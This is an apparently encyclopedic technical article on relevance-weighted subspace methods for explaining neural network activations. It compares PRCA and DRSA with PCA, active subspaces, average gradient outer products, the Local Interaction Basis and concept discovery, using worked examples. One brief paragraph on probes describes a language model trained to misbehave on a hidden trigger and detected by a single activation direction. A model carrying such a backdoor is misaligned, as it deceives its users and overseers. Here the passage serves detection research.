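# Relevance-weighted subspace methods for explaining neural network activations

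## Activations, directions and relevance

Relevance-weighted subspace methods explain a trained neural network's predictions by finding the few directions in an internal layer that contribute most to the output. They belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the decisions of opaque models open to inspection. A layer may produce hundreds or thousands of numbers for each input, too many to interpret without some reduction, and the usual tool keeps the directions along which the numbers vary most. But the output may depend on a direction that hardly varies and not on one that varies a great deal, so relevance-weighted methods select directions by their contribution to the prediction instead. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) developed this approach most fully in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. They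 proposed principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), which finds one maximally relevant subspace, and disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which finds several.

### Activation space

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer with $D$ neurons turns an input into $D$ numbers, its activation vector $a$, which can be treated as a point in a $D$-dimensional activation space. Image networks usually repeat the same neurons at every location of a grid laid over the picture, so a single image yields many activation vectors. A language model yields one for each word or word fragment. Chormai and colleagues sampled 20 random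 locations in each of 500 training images per class, giving 10,000 vectors per class.

One way to explain a layer is to note what each neuron responds to. This sometimes works, as with the curve-detecting neurons in image networks mentioned in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). But a neuron often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. Work on the internals of networks has increasingly moved away from single neurons for this reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

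The mismatch can arise with only two neurons. Suppose a layer represents stripes along the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and grass along $v = (0.8, -0.6)$, which are orthogonal unit vectors. (The layer has no ReLU, so activations can be negative.) An image with stripes at strength 5 and no grass gives $5u = (3, 4)$, and one with grass at strength 5 and no stripes gives $5v = (4, -3)$, so both neurons react to both concepts. An image with both at strength 5 gives $a = (7, 1)$, and nobody could tell from the 7 alone that 3 comes from the stripes and 4 from the grass. The two concepts are completely separate in this layer, but their directions don't line up with the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this kind of rotation alone makes neurons polysemantic.

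The better-known cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A space of $D$ dimensions can hold only $D$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours represented in two dimensions. The nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are active on any one input. Most of the potential collisions then never happen, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks and left open how far it extends to real ones. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons also occur when there are enough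 neurons for every feature.

Whichever cause is at work, the direction is a better unit than the neuron, but the cause does affect how well concepts can be separated. A method that divides activation space into orthogonal subspaces can in principle recover the concepts of a layer that is merely rotated, but it cannot give every concept its own subspace when there are more concepts than dimensions.

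For a concept with a direction $u$ of length one, the dot product $u^\top a$ (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures the concept's strength in an activation vector $a$. With $a = (7, 1)$ and the stripes direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, this is $0.6 \cdot 7 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 5$. Multiplying $u$ by this number gives the projection of $a$ onto $u$, $5u = (3, 4)$. The remainder, $(4, -3)$, is the grass component.

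A subspace extends this to several directions at once. The columns of a matrix $U$ are $d$ unit vectors at right angles to each other. Then $U^\top a$ lists the $d$ strengths, and $UU^\top a$ is the projection, a vector with $D$ entries that keeps only the part of $a$ inside the subspace. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line, which is some reason to allow more than one direction per concept.

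### Principal component analysis

The standard way to choose a few directions is principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. Barez and colleagues trace its use on neural networks to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the internal states of a small recurrent network to track how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word.

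Take a single direction first. The average squared strength of the activations along $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(u^\top a)^2] = u^\top\, \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\, u,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a dataset and $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ is a $D \times D$ matrix that holds, for every pair of neurons, the average product of their activations. PCA picks the unit vector that makes this quantity largest. Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint $u^\top u = 1$ gives

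$$\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\, u = \lambda u.$$

A vector that satisfies such an equation is called an eigenvector. The matrix scales it without turning it, and the scaling factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by $u^\top$ shows that the average squared strength along an eigenvector equals $\lambda$. So the best single direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the best $d$-dimensional subspace consists of the top $d$ eigenvectors. Standard numerical software computes these eigenvectors directly.

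This is uncentred PCA, which measures spread from zero. The more familiar centred form first subtracts the mean activation vector $\mu$, so it uses the covariance matrix, $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top] - \mu\mu^\top$. The top directions of the two forms can be orthogonal. Suppose a layer of two neurons produces $(10, 1)$ on half of the inputs and $(10, -1)$ on the other half. The top direction in uncentred PCA is the first neuron's axis, because the activations lie farthest from zero along it. In centred PCA it is the second neuron's axis, because the first neuron's output does not vary. Chormai and colleagues use the uncentred form as their comparison because PRCA reduces to it in a special case.

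People usually judge a PCA subspace by the fraction of variance it explains, which is the sum of the eigenvalues it keeps divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. (For uncentred PCA, "variance" is a slight misnomer, but the ratio works the same way.) This fraction measures how well the subspace can reconstruct the activations, because replacing every activation vector with its projection onto the subspace gives an average squared error equal to the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. Maximizing the explained variance is therefore the same as minimizing this error. *Distributed Principal Component Analysis for Wireless Sensor Networks* starts from the reconstruction error and arrives at the same eigenvector equation.

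PCA does not use the network's output. If we replaced all the later layers so that the network predicted something else, PCA on the same activations would return the same directions.

### Attribution and relevance

A classifier computes a score for each class, such as "basketball". An attribution rule splits the score for one class into contributions from the individual inputs, and each input's contribution is called its relevance.

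Perhaps the simplest rule is gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$R_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The linear model $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0 \cdot x_3$ has slopes 2, −1 and 0. For the input $x = (3, 1, 50)$, multiplying each slope by its input value gives relevances of 6, −1 and 0. So $x_1$ raises the score by 6, $x_2$ lowers it by 1, and $x_3$ has no effect, although its value is the largest of the three.

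The relevances add up to 5, which is the model's score. This property is called conservation, and it lets us read relevances as shares of a total. If we add a constant 4 to the model, the score becomes 9, but the relevances still add up to 5. The difference is the model's score when every input is zero. In general, conservation means that the relevances sum to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, where the reference point $\tilde{x}$ stands for "feature absent". Zero is a common reference point, but a different one can give different relevances. If the ordinary value of $x_2$ were 1, for example, it would be odd to say that a value of 1 lowered the score.

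A linear model has the same slope at every input, which leaves few other choices in how to attribute its score. In a deep network the slope changes from one input to the next, and gradient × input uses only the slope at the given input. Chormai and colleagues derive conservation for gradient × input in piecewise linear networks whose output scales in proportion to their input, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. Other rules handle the nonlinearity differently. Integrated gradients average the slope along a path from the reference point, Shapley values average a feature's effect over all possible sets of the other features, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network one layer at a time.

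For images, the result is usually presented as a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its relevance, often red for evidence in favour of the class and blue for evidence against it. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but doesn't separate the different reasons for the classification. In one example from Chormai and colleagues, VGG16, a widely used image classifier, recognises basketball from the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball, and an ordinary heatmap colours all four red without distinguishing them.

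We can avoid this by applying attribution inside the network. The arithmetic above also works if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are three activations in a middle layer and $f$ is all the layers that follow. Their relevances then give each neuron's share of the score. A small extension gives the relevance of a direction.

### What varies, what one can read out, and what the model uses

Suppose the three numbers in the same model are a layer's activations, and that across a dataset $x_1$ and $x_2$ range evenly from 0 to 4 while $x_3$ ranges evenly from 0 to 100. We can ask three different questions about this layer.

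$x_3$ varies far more than the other coordinates, so PCA's top direction lies almost exactly along that axis and explains more than 99% of the variance.

One can read out all three numbers, including $x_3$. The standard tool for this is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on the activations to predict a property of interest, such as the tense of a verb.

What does the model use? Only $x_1$ and $x_2$.

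These questions are easy to confuse because their answers often overlap in practice. The difference between what can be read out of the activations and what the network uses has received the most study. Even a linear probe can find features the network doesn't use. In the toy model, a linear probe for $x_3$ only has to copy it, so the probe is perfectly accurate even though $x_3$ has no effect on the output. This contradicts a common view, recorded in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that linear probes reveal features the network uses and that the risk of finding unused ones comes with more complex probes.

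Trained networks behave in the same way. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained sentence models on an ordinary dataset and on a control dataset built so that a given linguistic property could not help with the task. Probes trained on the frozen models recovered the property about equally well in both cases. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that probes can sometimes recover the correct answer from the internal state of a language model that goes on to give a false one.

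Probes can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that its makers had trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. A single direction, computed from a few contrasting prompts unrelated to the trigger, separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. That is enough to detect triggered inputs, whether or not the model relies on that direction, but not enough to explain why the model misbehaves.

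Relevance is an estimate of what a model uses. Different attribution rules can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and Barez and colleagues conclude that attribution alone cannot establish what information a model depends on. To check a claim of relevance, researchers have to alter the supposedly relevant part and see whether the output changes.

### Forerunners in statistics

Long before deep learning, researchers objected that variance is a poor guide for a particular task. Chormai and colleagues list several earlier attempts to steer PCA towards a task. M. L. Imhoff (1982), and later S. J. Fraser and A. A. Green (1987), used what became known as directed PCA to analyse remotely sensed images. This method selects the measurements relevant to the task and then runs ordinary PCA on those alone. Supervised PCA, which Elnaz Barshan and colleagues published in 2011, includes the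 data's labels in the quantity it maximises. Partial least squares looks for directions in the inputs that vary together with a target.

These methods all take their guidance from the task, either through an analyst's selection of measurements or through the correct answers in the data. This works well for prediction but is less suitable for explaining a trained network, because the network may reach its predictions in a way that the correct answers don't reveal, and the purpose of explaining it is often to find faulty reasoning. Chormai and colleagues therefore took the guidance from the trained network's own response to its activations. PRCA keeps the eigenvector calculation of PCA but changes the matrix it uses.

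## Why variance misses directions a model uses, and when relevance misleads

PRCA rates a direction by how far the activations extend along it and how strongly the model responds there. The model's response to an activation vector $a$ is the context vector $c$, whose entries satisfy $a_i c_i = R_i$, the relevance of neuron $i$. Under gradient × input, $c$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. Under LRP, $c_i$ is the neuron's relevance divided by its activation, or zero if the neuron is inactive. Chormai and colleagues showed that with either rule the relevance of a subspace $U$ is

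$$R = (U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c).$$

For a single direction $u$ this is the product $(u^\top a)(u^\top c)$, and its average over a dataset is $u^\top\, \mathbb{E}[ac^\top]\, u$. The matrix in the middle is usually not symmetric. Adding its transpose only doubles the result, and the sum

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[ac^\top + ca^\top]$$

is symmetric, so the eigenvector calculation of PCA applies to it. PRCA keeps the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalues, and the average relevance along each one is half its eigenvalue. If $c$ equals $a$ on every input, $\Sigma$ is just $2\,\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and PRCA gives the same directions as uncentred PCA.

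### An example with two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the later layers compute $y = a_2$. The layer produces $(3, 1)$ on half of the inputs and $(-3, 1)$ on the other half. (This example is not taken from the literature.) The output is always 1 and does not depend on $a_1$.

For PCA, the matrix is

$$\mathbb{E}[aa^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

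so the top direction is the first neuron's axis, which explains 90% of the variance. Projecting the activations onto it leaves $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Centring doesn't help. Since $a_2$ never changes, the first axis then explains all of the variance.

For PRCA we also need the model's response, which under gradient × input is $c = (0, 1)$ on every input. This gives

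$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top direction is the second neuron's axis. Its average relevance is 1, which equals the model's output, and projecting the activations onto it leaves that output unchanged. Chormai and colleagues illustrate the same advantage with a synthetic two-dimensional dataset.

Now add 3 to the unused activation, so that the layer produces $(0, 1)$ and $(6, 1)$. The model still ignores $a_1$ and still outputs 1 every time. But the matrix becomes

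$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are $1 \pm \sqrt{10}$, or 4.16 and −2.16. The top direction is $(0.585, 0.811)$, so PRCA now mixes the neuron the model uses with one it doesn't. This direction has an average relevance of 2.08, more than twice the output, and the perpendicular direction has −1.08.

We can also project the activations onto each candidate direction and pass the result to the model:

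| Activations kept | Output on (0, 1) | Output on (6, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PRCA's top direction | 0.66 | 3.50 | 2.08 |
| Uncentred PCA's top direction | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| Second neuron's axis | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PRCA's direction gives different outputs for two inputs for which the model gives the same output. Its mean squared error is also higher than that of PCA's direction (3.19 against 0.47), although PCA uses no information about the model. Both are far less accurate than the second neuron's axis, which reproduces the output exactly.

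### How an ignored neuron gets in

The average relevance of a direction $u = (u_1, u_2)$, written out in full, is

$$u_1^2\,\mathbb{E}[a_1c_1] + u_1u_2\big(\mathbb{E}[a_1c_2] + \mathbb{E}[a_2c_1]\big) + u_2^2\,\mathbb{E}[a_2c_2].$$

Because the model ignores the first neuron, $c_1$ is always zero and two of the four averages vanish. The term $u_1u_2\,\mathbb{E}[a_1c_2]$ remains, which multiplies the activation of the ignored neuron by the response to the neuron the model uses. A direction that contains a little of both neurons includes this product, even though the first neuron has no influence on the output.

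In the shifted example, the formula gives a relevance of $3u_1u_2 + u_2^2$, which equals 1 along the second neuron's axis. Tilting the direction from that axis towards the first neuron by a small angle $\theta$ (in radians) changes the relevance to roughly $1 + 3\theta - \theta^2$. The gain is proportional to the angle and the loss to its square, so a small enough tilt always increases the relevance. The best angle is about 36 degrees. In the original example, $a_1$ averaged zero, so $\mathbb{E}[a_1c_2]$ was zero and tilting could not increase the relevance.

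An ignored neuron can therefore enter PRCA's top direction whenever its activation goes together with the model's response to other neurons. For this to happen, both only need to have non-zero averages. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so every neuron that ever fires has a positive average. Chormai and colleagues take their activations from VGG16 after a ReLU, so the shifted example is the more realistic of the two. The effect may still be small in a real layer, because responses to different neurons can have opposite signs and cancel, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

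The effect also has no upper limit. If the ignored activation averages $m$ and the rest of the example stays the same, the top relevance is $\tfrac12\big(1 + \sqrt{1 + m^2}\big)$. For $m = 30$, the top relevance is 15.5 and the relevance of the perpendicular direction is −14.5, although the model outputs 1.

The relevances of the two directions still add up to the output, as conservation requires, because one exceeds the output by as much as the other falls below zero. But a negative remainder can occur without any inhibition. Nothing in $y = a_2$ counts against the output, and the −1.08 comes entirely from the angle of the directions PRCA chooses. Inhibition is still plausible in a trained classifier, where some features do count against a class. Chormai and colleagues infer from their image experiments that activations contain some inhibitory signal, which projecting onto the top PRCA components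 reduces.

Chormai and colleagues prove that if $c$ is a non-negative multiple of $a$ on a given input, no subspace has negative relevance on that input. No subspace can then have more relevance than the total either. An excess therefore requires activations and responses that point in different directions, which is also when PRCA is supposed to improve on PCA.

PRCA fails in the same way when the model would respond strongly to a neuron that is never active. Suppose the model is $y = 3a_1 + a_2$ and the layer produces $(0, 1)$ on every input. The context vector is $(3, 1)$, and $\Sigma$ is the same matrix as before, so PRCA picks the same direction with the same relevance of 2.08. Because swapping $a$ and $c$ leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged, PRCA can't distinguish a large activation that the model ignores from a strong response to an activation that never occurs.

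### Relevance and preserving the output

Finding the most relevant subspace and finding the one that best preserves the model's output are different objectives. PRCA maximizes the average of $(U^\top a)^\top(U^\top c)$, which does not penalize a subspace for overshooting. To preserve the output, we would instead minimize the average of $\big(f(a) - f(UU^\top a)\big)^2$, where $f$ stands for the later layers. In the example, the tilted direction scores better on the first objective, and the second neuron's axis scores better on the second.

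Chormai and colleagues contrast their aim, to find a subspace that expresses as much of the evidence for a class as possible, with earlier work on whether a set of concepts could restore a model's full accuracy. Their choice is defensible for a heatmap of the evidence for "basketball", but a high relevance score can't by itself support the claim that a subspace contains everything the model needs.

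### The choice of zero

Shifting the activations from $(-3, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$ and $(6, 1)$ changed their position relative to zero, but not their spread or the model's output. PRCA's result changes because its relevance formula uses zero as the reference point. For the first neuron, zero is the average activation in the original example but one of the two extremes in the shifted one.

To use another reference point $\tilde{a}$, we replace $a$ in the formula by $a - \tilde{a}$. In the shifted example, $\tilde{a} = (3, 0)$ restores the original answer, because the activations relative to this point are again $(-3, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$. This choice makes sense if, on other kinds of input, the first neuron also averages 3 and the second is inactive. One principled way to choose $\tilde{a}$ is to average the activations over the other classes.

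The average over the same dataset fails here, although it seems a more obvious choice. This average is $(3, 1)$, and the activations relative to it are $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, which average to zero. If $c$ is constant, the whole matrix $\Sigma$ is therefore zero, and PRCA cannot distinguish between directions.

### One direction per linear read-out

The example has a constant response because its output is a linear function of the activations. Many classifiers end in the same way, with a class score that is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. In that case $c$ is the weight vector $w$ on every input, and if $\mu$ is the average activation vector, PRCA's matrix is

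$$\Sigma = \mu w^\top + w\mu^\top.$$

However large the layer, this matrix has at most two non-zero eigenvalues:

$$\mu^\top w + \|\mu\|\,\|w\| \quad\text{and}\quad \mu^\top w - \|\mu\|\,\|w\|.$$

A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so at most one eigenvalue is positive, and only one PRCA component can have positive average relevance. Its direction bisects the angle between $\mu$ and $w$. The spread of the activations around their average has no effect. If $\phi$ is the angle between $\mu$ and $w$ and the average score is positive, the top relevance is $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\cos\phi)$ times that score. In the shifted example, $\cos\phi$ is 0.316, so the factor is again 2.08. The factor is 1 only if $\mu$ and $w$ are parallel.

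This limits what PRCA can separate. Suppose that $y = a_1 + a_2$ and that the layer produces $(1, 0)$ for images with a ball and $(0, 1)$ for images with a court. The ball and the court are distinct pieces of evidence, but PRCA returns the diagonal $(0.71, 0.71)$ with a relevance of 1 and the other diagonal with a relevance of 0. DRSA separates them by searching for the mutually orthogonal subspaces that score highest on a different objective. It sets negative relevances to zero on each input and takes the root mean square of each subspace's relevance over the inputs, which rewards subspaces that are highly relevant to some inputs. It then averages the square roots of these values over the subspaces and squares the result, which favours a balance between the subspaces. The two neurons' axes score 0.71 on DRSA's objective, compared with 0.25 for PRCA's pair of diagonals.

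PRCA can find more relevant directions in the middle of a network, where the slope differs between inputs and $c$ varies. The matrix is then an average over many different responses and can have many positive eigenvalues. Chormai and colleagues mostly use such layers.

### Three matrices compared

PCA uses $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and PRCA uses $\mathbb{E}[ac^\top + ca^\top]$. The remaining combination, $\mathbb{E}[cc^\top]$, measures how strongly the model responds along each direction regardless of the activations. Engineers and statisticians have used this matrix for a long time under other names. The table shows the three averages for a single neuron in five simple cases, with $c$ as the slope of the output:

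| Activation | Output | Variance, E[a²] | Response, E[c²] | Relevance, E[ac] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or −3 | does not depend on a | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| always 0 | 5a | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| always 1 | a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or −3 | a | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 or −3 | absolute value of a | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Variance can be high for a neuron that the model ignores, and the response measure can be highest for a neuron that never activates. Relevance is correctly zero for each of these neurons on its own, and becomes misleading only when neurons combine.

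In the fourth row, the output is the activation itself, yet the average relevance is zero because contributions of 3 and −3 cancel. A low average relevance therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores a direction. Chormai and colleagues propose, as future work, finding irrelevant subspaces and pruning them from the model, but pruning the neuron in the fourth row would destroy the output. Cancellation is less of a worry when PRCA is used to find evidence for one class and the average covers only images of that class, as in their experiments, because most of the contributions should then have the same sign.

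All three matrices also depend on the scale of the neurons, which is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and added constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's predictions. The neuron's variance entry then grows a hundredfold, and its response entry shrinks a hundredfold. Its own relevance, $\mathbb{E}[a_ic_i]$, stays the same, which is an advantage of relevance. But the cross terms $\mathbb{E}[a_ic_j]$ grow tenfold, so PRCA's directions still move. If the ignored neuron in the shifted example produced 0 and 0.6 instead of 0 and 6, the model would make the same predictions, but PRCA's top direction would be $(0.15, 0.99)$, which is almost correct.

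### Active subspaces

The best-developed theory for the response matrix comes from engineering. A fluid simulation, for example, may depend on a hundred input parameters, and each run may take a lot of computation. Engineers therefore fit a faster approximation to a few runs, but the number of runs needed for a good fit grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) addressed this by looking for a few directions in the input space along which the output changes most. The paper calls the span of these directions the active subspace, following a 2010 thesis by Russi.

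One of their examples is $f(x_1, x_2) = \exp(0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2)$. Standard sensitivity analysis varies the inputs separately and correctly concludes that $x_1$ matters more than $x_2$. But it misses the more important fact that $f$ changes only along the direction $(0.7, 0.3)$ and is flat along $(-0.3, 0.7)$, so it is really a function of the single variable $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$.

To find such directions, Constantine and colleagues sample points from the input space, compute the gradient at each and average its outer product:

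$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f\, \nabla f^\top\big].$$

This is $\mathbb{E}[cc^\top]$ with gradients as the response, so the method is uncentred PCA on the gradients instead of the inputs. Each eigenvalue of $C$ is the average squared slope of $f$ along its eigenvector. An eigenvalue of zero means $f$ doesn't change along that direction. In the exponential example, every gradient is a multiple of $(0.7, 0.3)$, so one gradient is enough to find the active subspace. The method remains in use, for example in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026).

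Applied to the two-neuron model $y = a_2$, the method returns the second neuron's axis both before and after the shift, since the gradient is $(0, 1)$ wherever the activations lie. It also comes with a guarantee that PRCA lacks. If we keep the top $n$ of $m$ directions, the best approximation that uses only those satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - F)^2\big] \le C_1(\lambda_{n+1} + \dots + \lambda_m),$$

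where $F$ is the approximation, the $\lambda$s are the discarded eigenvalues and $C_1$ is a constant that depends on the range and distribution of the inputs. Small discarded eigenvalues therefore guarantee a small error in the output, provided that the constant is moderate.

For each value of the coordinates it keeps, the approximation $F$ averages $f$ over the values that the discarded coordinates take, whereas projection sets those coordinates to zero. The difference matters when a discarded coordinate usually lies far from zero. Projection then removes the coordinate's typical contribution, which averaging retains, and may give the later layers an activation vector they don't normally receive. Checking a subspace by projecting onto it is therefore a different test from the one in the theorem.

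The bound is also sensitive to errors in the directions themselves. If the estimated eigenvectors are off by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes

$$C_1\Big(\varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n} + \sqrt{\lambda_{n+1} + \dots + \lambda_m}\Big)^2,$$

so the large eigenvalues, which had dropped out, come back in. When nothing else is known about a function with $m$ inputs, Constantine and colleagues note that one needs at least $m$ gradients to estimate the matrix, and possibly more.

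A more serious limitation for neural networks is that gradients are local. Suppose a layer's activations fall into two separate clusters, and the output is 0 throughout one, 1 throughout the other, and changes only between them. Every sampled gradient is then zero, although the output depends on which cluster the activations are in. The theorem gives no guarantee here because the constant $C_1$ is not finite for such a distribution. Constantine and colleagues similarly warn that sampled gradients may miss the true directions when a function varies only in a small part of its domain, and give a step function as an extreme case.

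### Average gradient outer products in language models

In machine learning, the same matrix is called the average gradient outer product (AGOP). *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces it to statistical work from 1989 onwards. Interest in it grew after *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reported a link between the matrix and a network's weights. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, $W^\top W$ shows which directions in the layer's input the weights amplify. In trained networks, $W^\top W$ was approximately proportional to the AGOP of the whole network with respect to that layer's input, so layers seem to learn to amplify the directions to which the output is sensitive. The match was closer in settings where researchers expect networks to learn features, such as finite-width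 networks that start with weights near zero.

The AGOP requires only a predictor with a gradient, so it can also let other kinds of models learn features. A recursive feature machine does this by alternately fitting a predictor and computing its AGOP, with each new fit giving more weight to the directions in which the AGOP is large.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied recursive feature machines to the activations of language models. They start with prompts labelled 1 if they express a concept, such as harmfulness, and 0 if they don't. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough. For each layer they take the activation vector at the last token and train a predictor of the label. The predictor is a kernel machine, which judges a new activation vector by its similarity to the training vectors, where similarity depends on the distance

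$$\sqrt{(x - z)^\top M (x - z)}.$$

At first $M$ is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. After each round of training, the predictor's AGOP replaces $M$, so differences along the directions that influenced the prediction count for more in the next round. The top eigenvectors of the final matrix are the concept's directions in that layer. There can be several, so the method can represent a concept that occupies a subspace, while difference in means or linear regression yields only one direction. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses the method alongside those two simpler methods and PCA.

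This procedure takes the gradient of the concept predictor and never uses the language model's output. In terms of the earlier three-way distinction, it relies on labels supplied by people to find what can be read out of the activations, so the directions it finds could in principle represent a feature that the language model ignores. Beaglehole and colleagues also successfully steer the model's answers by adding these directions to the activations, which is separate evidence that the model responds to them.

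### The Local Interaction Basis

PCA uses only the activations, and active subspaces use only the response. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) combines the two, but differently from PRCA. The method is meant to give each layer new coordinates that leave out whatever the network doesn't use, with each coordinate connected to as few coordinates in the next layer as possible.

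They start at the last layer and work backwards. In each layer they first centre the activations, rotate them onto their principal components, drop the components with practically no variance and rescale the rest so that each has a variance of 1. Statisticians call this whitening. They then compute the Jacobian, a table of the slopes of every feature in the next layer with respect to every direction in the current one. Summing the products of these slopes over the next layer's features and averaging over the data gives

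$$M_{jj'} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i J_{ij}J_{ij'}\Big].$$

This is the response matrix for all of the next layer's features together instead of a single output. Its eigenvectors are the new coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues drop directions with an eigenvalue close to zero, because they have almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by their influence. They got similar results when they computed the slopes with respect to the final layer.

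After whitening, each slope measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in activation, so a direction counts only if activations vary along it and it has an effect. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 no longer makes a difference. The method also squares the slopes, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel as they did in the fourth row of the table.

We can try this on the shifted example by letting $a_2$ be 0 or 2, independently of $a_1$, so that the output varies. The averages are still 3 and 1, and PRCA depends only on the averages when the read-out is linear, so it returns the same tilted direction as before. The Local Interaction Basis drops the first neuron and keeps the second. If $a_2$ is always 1, the Local Interaction Basis discards it in the first step because it doesn't vary, and assigns the whole output to a constant term. This is correct for its purpose,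 which is to account for differences between inputs, whereas PRCA accounts for the score as measured from zero. A feature that is present in every image of a class contributes to the score but not to any difference between those images.

Bushnaq and colleagues also provide some evidence that trained networks contain high-variance directions they don't use. They trained five small transformers to add numbers modulo 113 and graphed how strongly the features in each layer influence those in the next. In all five models, many PCA features just before the final layer had no visible influence on the output. They note that this comparison is slightly unfair to PCA, because a linear map follows immediately and PCA could be run after it instead. The layer between the attention step and the rest of the network is a better test, because no such fix exists there. Among the first 25 features of each model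 at that layer, they counted 14 apparently unused features for PCA and 3 for their own basis, summed over the five models. They counted by eye and expected some false positives. Only about one PCA feature in nine appeared unused, so variance was a mediocre but usable guide in these models.

The approach didn't work as well on language models, where the new coordinates were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect this is because the method allows no more features than dimensions, while a model that uses superposition would have more. PRCA and DRSA have the same limit.

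### Finding structure first

The alternatives to PCA so far have all used a model's response to choose the directions. One can also find structure in the activations without using any output, and then assess how relevant each part is.

This order works better in the shifted example. Centred PCA finds the two neurons' axes, and scoring them by relevance correctly gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second, regardless of the shift. PRCA uses the same relevance formula but goes wrong because it searches all directions for the highest score, and so finds the ones whose scores the cross terms inflate most. Scoring directions chosen on other grounds avoids this bias, but it only works if the structure in the activations happens to separate what the model uses from what it doesn't.

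In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) developed this approach for image classifiers. They collect activation vectors from many image locations and group them by sparse subspace clustering, which aims to write each vector as a combination of as few others as possible. Vectors that appear in each other's combinations probably lie in the same subspace. They then use PCA to find a basis for each cluster's subspace. The subspaces can have different dimensions and needn't be at right angles to each other. An extra component, the orthogonal complement, contains whatever they leave out.

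Any activation vector then splits uniquely into one part per concept, $a = \sum_l a^l$. The length of $a^l$ at each location shows where the concept is present in the image, and Vielhaben and colleagues call this map a concept activation map. To score relevance, they use the last layer, where the class score is $w^\top a$ plus a constant. The relevance of concept $l$ is $w^\top a^l$, and these relevances sum to the class score minus the constant. The method uses the model's own weights, so it needs no separate attribution rule.

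Their approach has two advantages over relevance-first methods. It finds concepts without a target output, so it works on a network that has learned only general image features and has no classes yet, and one set of concepts can serve many classes, while PRCA has to start again for each. It also keeps activation and relevance separate, so it can show what the model represents but does not use for a given class. In an image of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues found concepts that they describe roughly as windows and livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. The orthogonal complement, which mainly covered the background, was slightly active but contributed negatively to the score. PRCA's top components would not show such a part. Across ten classes, the activation maps had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the positive parts of the relevance maps, so the two contain noticeably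 different information.

Vielhaben and colleagues also object that the method of Chormai and colleagues requires subspaces to be orthogonal. Nothing in training makes related concepts, such as a dog's head and its fur, orthogonal. When they forced their own subspaces to be orthogonal, usually only one contributed much to the prediction. This fits the earlier result for linear read-outs but doesn't follow from it. At the last layer there is a single weight vector to divide among the subspaces, so if one orthogonal subspace contains most of it, little is left for the others.

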